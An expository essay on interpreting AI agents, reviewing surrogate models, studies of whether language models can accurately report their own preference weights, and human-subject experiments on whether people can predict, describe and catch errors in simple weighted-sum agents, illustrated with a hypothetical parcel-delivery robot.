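A surrogate can imitate an agent fairly well and still play badly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier version of this work, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fitted surrogates to a few situations on the borders between actions. For Ms. Pac-Man, they used only 36 situations, and a logistic regression matched the PPO agent 82.9% of the time but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched the DQN agent only 54.7% of the time but outscored it.

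One reason is that errors build up. If a surrogate of the parcel robot has a fidelity of 95% and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of passing 20 junctions without a mistake. After a mistake it may be in a part of the building that the original robot would never have entered. The record contains no choices from there, so further mistakes become more likely. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Choosing the wrong engine high above the ground may not matter, but the same mistake just before touchdown can cause a crash.

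In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this drift. They grouped the situations the agent had met, added a little random noise to the centre of each group and recorded what the original network would do there, so the surrogate also learns from situations slightly off the agent's usual path. Their agents choose amounts, such as how hard a car should accelerate. The surrogate divides the possible situations into regions and fits a separate weighted sum in each, so a reader must first find out which region applies. On nine control tasks, the surrogates were smaller than those produced by earlier methods and imitated the original agents more accurately.

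Lopez-Miguel and colleagues want a surrogate's score to be close to the original's. By that standard, the logistic regression that achieved 198.4% of the DQN lander's score failed, because it performed much better than the agent it was meant to imitate. It matched the agent in 73.0% of situations, while the decision tree matched in 78.0% but achieved less than half the agent's score. Qian and colleagues treat score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent with something readable, but explaining why the original agent crashed requires fidelity, especially in the situations just before the crash.

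Neither measure determines the weights. Qian and colleagues also compared *ReShap* with SILVER, the method it extends, on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. For a PPO agent, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and its speed of rotation equal weight, while *ReShap*'s gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the speed. The two methods performed comparably, but someone who took the weights as the agent's priorities would get a different answer from each.

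### What the participants had to do

*ReShap* also includes a study with 50 people. It tested only the decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man, so it can't show whether people find a weighted sum easier or harder to follow. In each of four questions, participants used the tree to work out which action it would choose in a given game situation. The researchers recorded their answers and how long they took. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

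The participants probably used the tree from the 2025 paper by Qian and colleagues, because the questions fit it. They don't fit the tree published in *ReShap*, which starts by checking feature 13, because none of them gives a value for that feature. One question gives values of 6,187.5 for feature 2, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,892.5 for feature 12. The tree from the 2025 paper first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, and then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three are true here, so the answer is action 7.

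A person can answer correctly by comparing three pairs of numbers, without knowing what the features measure or what the game is. The task therefore tests whether people can carry out the surrogate's rule, which is simulatability in Lipton's strict sense. It doesn't test whether they can predict the original agent, which sometimes acts differently from the tree. The trust ratings don't measure this either, since people can trust a surrogate that mispredicts the agent.

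### Asking a language model for its own weights

An engineer can ask a language model to explain its own choices instead of using a surrogate, but the explanation may sound reasonable without being true. For example, an explanation that price mattered most in choosing a flat may just repeat what most people care about.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo or Thor choosing a refrigerator. Every option had five attributes, which for condos included floor area and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Given two options, the agent always chose the one with the higher weighted sum.

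The researchers then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini further (fine-tuned them) on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The training examples showed the options and the choices but never the agents' weights. The researchers then gave each model 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression to estimate the factor weights from its answers. These estimates closely matched the agents' random weights, so the models had learned the preferences.

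Finally, the researchers showed the models pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without saying which option they would choose. They did this ten times per agent and averaged the answers. Each choice and each report took place in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't work out its weights from its earlier choices. The table gives the correlations.

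| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights estimated from choices, against the random targets | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights, against those estimated from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
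| Preferences the models already had, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The third row is the control. It shows the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices and did hardly better than chance. If common sense were enough to guess the weights, they should have done about as well as the fine-tuned models, so the fine-tuned models must have got their information from the fine-tuning.

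To see whether training could make the reports more accurate, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, on one example of a correct report for each of 50 agents. They tested the models on the other 50 agents, then swapped the two groups and averaged the results. They used the random targets as the correct answers, not the weights estimated from the models' choices, because any differences between the two may have come from common sense, and they didn't want to reward the models for reporting common sense.

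The last two rows test whether the improvement carries over to new agents. The models made 100 choices for each of 100 agents they had never seen, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, so they had to rely on whatever preferences they already attributed to such a person. Training on reports about the original agents also made reports about the new agents more accurate. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80, and the trained models come close to that.

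The evidence is weaker for these existing preferences than for the random ones. A model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean and its report about that choice can both come from the same general knowledge, so a different model with similar knowledge might have predicted the weights equally well. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to use the answer scale. The model rates how heavily it weighted each attribute from −100 to 100, but the question doesn't explain that a negative number means "less is better". A model that chooses quieter options might first report +80 for noise level, then learn from the examples to report −80.

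### What the correlations leave out

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights estimated from choices. After training, the correlation is 0.74, so they account for about 55% and leave nearly half unexplained.

For someone who wants to predict the model's choices, a more useful figure is how often the reported weights would lead to the same choice as the estimated ones. If the differences between options are random and unrelated across attributes, the share is roughly

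1 − arccos(r)/π

where *r* is the correlation and arccos gives an angle in radians. This comes to about two-thirds for the first reports and just over three-quarters after training, where guessing would give half. As a rough estimate, then, someone who relied on the trained models' reports would mispredict almost one choice in four.

Some of the mismatch comes from the study's design. The researchers estimated five weights from only 50 choices per agent, so the estimates contain errors, and even a perfectly accurate report wouldn't match them exactly. The question was also imprecise. Each prompt showed one pair of options, such as two vacuum systems with noise levels of 68 and 65 decibels, but not the range of noise levels across all the options. The regression measured every difference as a fraction of that range. As with the managers who set weights by importance alone, a model could have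 a clear preference and still report the wrong weight because it assumed a different range.

On the other hand, a correlation can make reports look more useful than they are. Adding or subtracting the same amount from every weight leaves the correlation unchanged but can change the agent's choices. Reported weights of 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5 correlate perfectly with the parcel robot's 5, 3 and 2, but with the reported weights the robot would take the corridor, which scores 3.9, instead of the atrium, which scores 3.7. The published correlations also pool 500 weights from 100 agents, so they don't show how many agents' weights a model reported badly.

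The estimated weights are themselves a surrogate, because logistic regression finds the weighted sum that best fits a model's choices whether or not the network computes such a sum. The experiment therefore shows that the models' reports partly agree with a good description of their behaviour, but it doesn't show how the network reaches a choice.

### Why accurate reports may not be introspection

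Plunkett and colleagues call the second round of fine-tuning "introspection training", but they don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have separately made the model choose low ceilings for Macbeth and made it likely to say that Macbeth prefers them. The model's report would then be accurate even if the model never examined how it made any choice.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in its field, but they agree that it leaves open whether the models retrieve a stored fact or monitor a decision as they make it. They also note that the reports concern stable preferences, not the calculation behind any one choice. Such reports may therefore fail to explain a particular decision. For example, a model could correctly report that it usually gives weight to price, yet have made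 today's choice because of the order in which it saw the options.

Their own experiments show that a self-report can easily seem to reveal more than it does. In one, Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, detected fairly well when researchers had altered its internal activity. But it often gave the same report when they had altered only the prompt, by telling it to be obsessed with some topic. It may have detected only that something was unusual.

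Plunkett and colleagues tested two models from 2024, so their correlations are a poor guide to how accurately current models would report their weights. But the method is easy to repeat. A team that relies on a model's stated weights can collect a few hundred of its choices, estimate the weights from them, and check whether the stated or estimated weights better predict choices left out of the estimate. Singh and colleagues note that anyone who can sample enough of a model's choices can recover its weights without asking for them, so a team that has run this check usually no longer needs the stated weights.

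Self-reports would be most valuable where nobody can collect enough choices to estimate the weights, such as in rare and serious decisions. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training models on decisions where their reports can be checked will also make the reports more accurate where they can't be. So far they have shown this only for new decisions of the same kind, each between two options with five numerical attributes. If a team needs to be sure of the weights, it can have the language model score the factors and use an ordinary program to multiply and add them, so that the stated weights determine the choice.

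## Testing whether people understand the agent

Even when the stated weights determine an agent's choices, people may be unable to use those weights. A porter may need to predict where the robot will go next, a manager may need to describe its priorities, and a safety officer may need to notice when it makes a mistake. All of them have to decide when to rely on the robot. Researchers have tested these four abilities, and people who do well on one often do badly on another.

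A porter who has noticed that the robot tends to avoid crowds can predict most of its choices without knowing how much clearance it would give up for faster progress. A manager who knows all three weights may still not notice that the scanner has missed a row of tables. Someone who trusts the robot completely will approve every choice it makes, including the bad ones.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether the same 200 people could both predict an AI's choices and describe its rule. Participants saw curves with one region highlighted and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI chose one class if the key region had a peak and the other if it had a valley. Participants learned the AI's answer after each of 20 practice curves but not during the 20 test curves. The 51 people who saw exactly correct highlighting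 predicted 69.0% of the answers on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some of them did very well, while others were close to guessing. Only 14 of the 51 could describe the rule, and across the study some people predicted accurately but described the wrong rule.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on how well people say they understand it. A test that asks people to predict an agent's next action is easy to score, but people can sometimes guess correctly, and a single action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. The test also fails if the explanation contains the answer. Given a table of each action's total, for example, anyone could predict the parcel robot's choice by picking the highest.

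### Working out a weighted sum by hand

The strictest way to test whether people can predict an agent is to have them carry out its calculation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people to each work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried. The inputs had letters instead of names, so people could not rely on general knowledge.

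For the regression and the network, a worksheet showed people what to multiply and add. They worked out whether the model's answer was yes or no, then said what it would be if one input changed slightly. For the second question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank spaces to redo them. The table shows how many people answered correctly.

| Model | Original input | After one change | Both |
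| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. More than half of the participants made at least one mistake on questions about a weighted sum with no more than five inputs.

The worksheet may have made the calculation harder than necessary. People had to turn the total into a probability by raising 2.7 to a power, then answer yes if the probability was at least 0.5. It is at least 0.5 whenever the total is zero or more, so they could have skipped this step. The parcel robot's rule doesn't include the step, but it needs a separate sum for every action.

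People took longer when the model needed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on the neural network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. Only the neural networks needed that many, so the difficulty could also come from the kind of model. Either way, the chess-sized decision described earlier, with 480 multiplications, is far beyond what most people could work out by hand.

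Instructions and a suitable display may help. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people learned to read each factor's contribution from a graph. The model adds the contributions, but the curve for one factor can depend on the level of another. Participants answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. This result isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table because the questions were different and about half of the participants rated themselves advanced or expert.

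### Visible weights and missed mistakes

Someone who can work out a model's answer may still not notice that the answer is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. The model used either eight factors or only two (bathrooms and floor area), and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in all but one case, the same predicted price, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

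The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After ten practice apartments, they saw twelve new ones. For each, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-factor model with its weights guessed its predictions most accurately.

They reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-factor model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't rely on it more, as their own estimates were no closer to its predictions. Relying on it more would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

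The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed why it was too high. The evidence was less clear for the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave much the same results.

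Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights overloaded people with information, so that they paid less attention to the apartment. Guessing the model's prediction may also have influenced people's own estimates. Those who saw the two-factor model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, so for the unusual apartments, the guess they entered before giving their own estimate may have been too high.

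For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 1,000 people and asked them to estimate all twelve prices before they learned about the model. They then measured how far people moved towards its prediction, a quantity called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Showing people two factors and their weights didn't raise this figure significantly compared with showing them eight factors and hiding the weights. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. Making their own estimates first may have led them to look more closely at the apartments.

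The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-factor model. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, and they warned some participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model's mistakes less. Participants who were warned corrected the mistakes more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

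This fits the overload explanation, because the warning drew attention back to the apartment. But a warning that tells everyone to adjust their estimates could also hide a difference that had some other cause. Overload would also explain why, in the first two experiments, the people who saw the model with eight visible weights were the worst at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices. However, the researchers had not planned to test for this pattern.

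They suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the weights until somebody wants them. The order matters because, in a pilot study, people who had seen the two weights made first estimates for a new apartment that were closer to the model's prediction, even though they hadn't seen that prediction yet. They had probably started using the weights, so their estimates were no longer an independent check.

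The model in these experiments only predicted prices. It had no actions to choose between, so participants never saw a table of contrasts or watched a choice play out. Contrasts might draw a porter's attention to what matters at a junction, or they might add to the overload. The experiments don't settle which, but they do show that visible weights can make a mistake harder to catch.

### Knowing when to rely on the agent

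Measuring reliance is harder than counting how often people agree with a model, because they should agree only when it is right. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested reliance on concept bottleneck models whose final step was a small neural network rather than a plain weighted sum.

In one study, 12 people with dermatology expertise each judged ten images of skin conditions, with suggestions from a model that was correct on 70% of the images. Participants could change the model's factor scores and see whether its suggestion changed. They agreed with its original suggestion 65.6% of the time on images where they changed the scores, compared with 81.8% where they didn't. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing the scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy.

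But a similar percentage doesn't mean people agreed with the right suggestions. Suppose a doctor agrees with the model on seven of ten images, and the model is also right on seven. If all three disagreements are on images the model got right, the doctor is correct on only four. Participants may also have changed scores mostly when they already doubted the suggestion. People who changed scores on at least one image were about as accurate overall (78.6%) as those who never did (78.0%), although the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

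In the other study, 104 people played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Its factors included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some people used a model that was right 98.9% of the time, and others used one that was right 81.3% of the time. Showing the factors improved play. With the better model, players who saw them chose the move a strategy guide recommended 91.0% of the time, against 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

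Letting players change the factor scores had no clear benefit beyond this. Furby and colleagues report that players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they changed scores and 77.1% of the others. But they counted agreement with either the original suggestion or a revised one, so changing scores gave players more ways to agree. Players agreed with the original suggestion about equally often on both kinds of move (76.7% and 77.1%).

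### What people learn from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people who had never taken an AI course watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent chose one of four areas of the map to attack.

The control group saw only the game and the agent's choices. The other three groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. The bars showed the agent's component values, and the saliency maps highlighted the objects that most affected each value. People predicted each choice before they saw the explanation for it, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions.

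At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group, but neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

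The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had learned to predict penalties while still making random moves. Eight people noticed that these predictions were exaggerated. All eight had seen the bars, but they were only about one in eight of the people who had. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death. Fifteen people noticed this, and ten of them had seen the maps.

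Better descriptions didn't lead to consistently better predictions. The group that predicted best varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. At one decision, 77% of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to attack a tank that was weak or threatening an ally. About two-thirds of those who predicted correctly had seen the bars. At another decision, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong. The agent's own health was important there, and the saliency maps showed this better than the bars did.

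Extra information sometimes made people's predictions worse. At three decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At one of these, the simple rule that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health was enough to predict its choice, but people with both explanations tried to account for much more. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The limits were generous, at 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

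### Inferring an agent's priorities

The 2022 study *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested whether people can work out an agent's priorities. In the study, 127 people judged four driving agents, and 159 judged three agents that played Pacman. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and changing lanes, participants said which the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

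Some participants saw short videos of the agent, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers chose which situations to show either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the agent's choice matters most. The bars improved people's answers in both games, but HIGHLIGHTS made a clear difference only in Pacman.

One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people recognised that it preferred speeding up.

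| What people saw | Random situations | Situations picked by HIGHLIGHTS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. The bars clearly helped, but even in the best group almost half the people answered incorrectly.

The Pacman result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers decided what each agent preferred partly by studying its Q-values, which the bars display, so people who saw the bars had some of the information used to define the right answers. The driving study avoids this problem because its right answers came from the rewards the researchers had set. The researchers also acknowledge that bars may be unusually well suited to questions about preferences.

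A bar shows how much reward the agent expects but not what it expects to happen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adds that information with a method called COViz. It makes a simulated driving agent take its second-best action, lets it drive normally for seven more steps, and shows the result in the same video as the agent's actual choice. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 participants tried three kinds. The table shows the share of questions about priorities that participants answered correctly.

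| Explanation | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of the agent's driving | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and COViz videos | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped them, but people in the first study did not have this advantage. More information improved people's answers here but made some predictions worse in the strategy game. One possible reason for the difference is that the videos showed the consequences that the bars represented, so the two were easy to connect. The tasks were also different.

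In the second study, though, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the videos alone first. In the first study, the plain summary had the highest average satisfaction rating and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. A builder who chose an explanation based on people's preferences would probably have rejected the most useful one.

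In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between ratings and results. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. For each question, 100 people saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour and picked its goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

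| Explanation | Correct | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although the sentence barely helped them. They were also overconfident. With the map, they felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those answers were right.

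The reward forecasts in this study gave amounts and times but didn't name the types of reward. People recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, because it was the only one that forecast negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time. Adding the types of reward to the forecasts would therefore probably help people recognise an agent's goals.

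### A test for the parcel robot

In one study, a builder can test all four abilities and whether people can say what would change a choice. The questions below use the parcel robot and its original junction, where the atrium beats the corridor by 6.7 to 6.6.

| Ability | Example question | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a choice | New carpet lowers the atrium's energy score from 0.5 to 0.4. Which way will the robot go? | The corridor, by 6.6 to 6.5 |
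| Say what would change a choice | The corridor has 90 centimetres of free space. How much would make the robot take it? | More than 1 metre |
| Describe priorities | Would the robot give up 0.1 of progress to gain 0.2 of clearance? | Yes, because it loses 0.5 points and gains 0.6 |
| Notice an error | The photograph shows tables across the atrium, but its clearance score is 0.9. Is anything wrong? | Yes, the score is too high |
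| Decide when to rely | Should the robot carry on or stop? | It depends on whether the choice is safe and sensible |

Before starting, the builder should write down the main comparisons and the score that would count as success on each task. The study could then run as follows:

1. Assign people at random to an explanation group or a control group. Everyone sees the same photographs, factor scores and robot choices. Only the explanation group sees the weights and the contrasts for each practice choice.
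2. Explain the task, check that people have understood it, and give them 20 practice junctions. After each prediction, show what the robot did.
3. Test them on 20 new junctions without feedback. Give the factor scores but not the totals or contrasts, which would reveal the answer.
4. Ask what would change the robot's choice and which trade-offs it would accept. Then ask people to describe its priorities in their own words.
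5. Show another 20 choices and ask whether to let the robot carry on. Make 16 of them sound and 4 of them bad.
6. Ask how confident people are and how well they think they understand the robot, but don't use these ratings to decide whether the explanation works.

A third group should do the fifth step without the robot, choosing each route themselves. Comparing their choices with the other groups' shows whether people do better with the robot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a group like this to show that the model improved people's judgments of ordinary apartments but worsened their judgments of an unusual one.

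The bad choices should have different causes. In one, the scanner could miss table tops, so the clearance score is wrong. In another, the scores could be right but leave out a wet floor. In a third, the robot could set off on a long route with 4% of its battery left. The robot adds the numbers correctly in all three, so people can't find the mistake just by checking the arithmetic. These cases should come near the end, with ordinary ones between them, because people may trust the robot less once they have seen it make a mistake.

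The builder can also give half of the explanation group a warning about unusual situations, to test whether it helps people catch mistakes. The tables would not trigger a warning based only on the factor scores, because a clearance of 0.9 looks normal. The warning would have to use the photograph or another sensor.

Time limits should match the job. A porter might get 20 seconds per junction, while an auditor might get ten minutes and a calculator. The builder should count unanswered questions as failures and also report them separately. Leaving them out would make a complicated explanation look better than it is.

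The number of people a study needs depends on how much their scores vary. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, which they expected to be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. In the group with fully correct highlighting, scores varied more than they had assumed, and a difference of 6.6 points between two groups was inconclusive. A small pilot gives a better estimate of the variation. Error detection needs larger groups because each person sees only a few bad choices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 150 to 250 people in each group. Towers and colleagues asked only four questions about each explanation, and afterwards recommended asking more and adding attention checks.

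For the predictions, the builder should work out what a simple strategy, such as always naming the shortest route, would score. For reliance, the results should give both the share of sound choices that people allowed and the share of bad ones that they stopped. One overall percentage isn't enough, because someone who lets the robot carry on every time gets 80% of the answers right but misses every bad choice. If the explanation group predicts the robot better but stops fewer bad choices than the control group, the display is making mistakes harder to notice, and the builder should change it before anyone relies on it.

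## Deciding whether such an agent counts as interpretable

A study like this shows whether particular people can use a particular display. Designers usually have to choose between a weighted sum and a neural network before such a study is possible, and many assume that the sum is interpretable and the network isn't. Researchers who dispute this often misunderstand each other because they are thinking of different parts of the design. Some are thinking of the factors' names, some of the number of terms, and some of the fact that the agent adds them up.

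### A calculation that is its own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for short sums in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow, and the usual remedy is to explain it with a second model, called a surrogate. Rudin points out that if the surrogate always gave the same answers, nobody would need the black box. If it sometimes gives different answers, its explanation is wrong in those cases, and users can't tell which ones. Jessica (2021), in *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse your uninterpretable model*, reports a similar complaint from a fellow blogger, who calls such explanations "stories" that match the black box's predictions without being connected to what it does.

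Rudin's alternative is a model so short that its calculation serves as its explanation. Rudin and Berk Ustun built one that estimates the risk that someone released from prison will be arrested again.

| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

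A total of 0 means a risk of 27%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 2 points. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 0. If a clerk has typed the wrong age, the person being scored can see the mistake and work out how much it changes the estimated risk.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts and prisons have used for similar predictions, uses up to 137 facts, and its formula is secret. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but couldn't show how much it had affected the score.

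This argument supports only short weighted sums of meaningful facts. Rudin holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the field and on who will use the model. Slack and colleagues' worksheet study showed that even a short sum takes some effort to work through.

### When the sum gets long

Zachary Lipton questioned linear models' reputation for being interpretable in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 KDnuggets article that he later expanded into *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton imagines a weighted sum that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of facts about a patient. A program could turn the largest contributions into a sentence about sugar intake and body mass. But if the model had a million factors, the evidence might be spread so thinly that the few largest would explain little of the diagnosis.

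The parcel robot would have the same problem with 1,000 factors. Suppose 505 of them each favour the atrium by 0.01 points and the other 495 each favour the corridor by the same amount. The atrium wins by 0.1 points, as before. Any ten reasons for choosing the atrium would be an arbitrary selection, and the robot could list ten equally good reasons for choosing the corridor.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions largely by adding up values for about 8,000 patterns, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2002). Its engineers could say what each pattern meant, but nobody could keep all 8,000 in mind while following a game.

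Lipton's other objections apply to shorter sums too. A model that predicts diabetes risk ought to give sugar intake a positive weight. But if the model also includes blood glucose, a much better predictor, training will shift weight to that factor, and sugar intake may end up with a very small or even negative weight. A factor with a large weight can also rarely matter, if it takes the same value 95% of the time.

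Engineers also tend to process the inputs of linear models heavily, whereas neural networks often work from nearly raw data. In a model that sorts documents, for example, a factor may be a word's frequency, adjusted for how common the word is elsewhere. Small changes to that adjustment can change the factor's weight. Lipton therefore suggests that designers may have to choose between a simple model with unreadable factors and a complicated model with readable ones.

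Lipton concedes that networks may be harder to understand than weighted sums when there are few factors. Even a long sum is clearer than a network to someone who asks about one factor at a time. People can calculate how a small change to any input would change the output of either kind of model, but for a network the answer holds only near the current input. In the robot with 1,000 factors, an engineer who raises factor 312 by a tenth knows exactly what that adds to the total in every situation. Still, neither kind of model gives a visitor a short and honest reason for the agent's choice.

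Rudin and Lipton disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin's example has five facts and Lipton's has up to a million, and a supporter of either could accept what the other says about their own example.

### The same robot with random names

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the names themselves. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts from a small diagram of causes, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret. Wentworth's argument against this impression has four steps:

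1. The computation doesn't use the names. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect somebody's sleep.
2. Replacing every name with a random string therefore leaves the content of the model unchanged.
3. To interpret a model is to connect its internal quantities to things in the world.
4. Without the names, making that connection is as hard for a node in the diagram as for a neuron in a network.

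Wentworth concludes that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their lack of named parts accurately reflects how little anyone knows about what the parts mean.

Wentworth calls the names "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language of much early AI. The phrase echoes Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* (2007), which retells a warning from Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. Programmers who do this assume what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead other people and especially themselves. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes it performs part of understanding. In another example, a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind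 as a link between two names. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program works as before but seems to contain much less knowledge.

Neural networks have the same problem even though their neurons are unnamed, because people still need words for their larger parts. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that the usual terms lead readers to believe that networks represent the world more richly than anyone has shown.

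McDermott's test is easy to run on the parcel robot. Renaming its factors x₁, x₂ and x₃ leaves its weights, scores and choice unchanged.

| Task | With accurate names | With random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the choice from a list of scores | Yes | Yes |
| Predict the choice by looking at the building | Roughly | No |
| Tell a visitor why the robot crossed the atrium | Yes | No |
| Calculate which recorded choices a new weight would change | Yes | Yes |
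| Know which weight to raise for faster deliveries | Yes | Only after experiments |
| Notice that a score is wrong | Often | No |

As Wentworth says, the factors' names account for most of the agent's interpretability in this table. But two of the tasks can be done without the names, so interpretability must involve more than connecting quantities to the world. A porter couldn't do the first task by hand for a neural network with unnamed parts.

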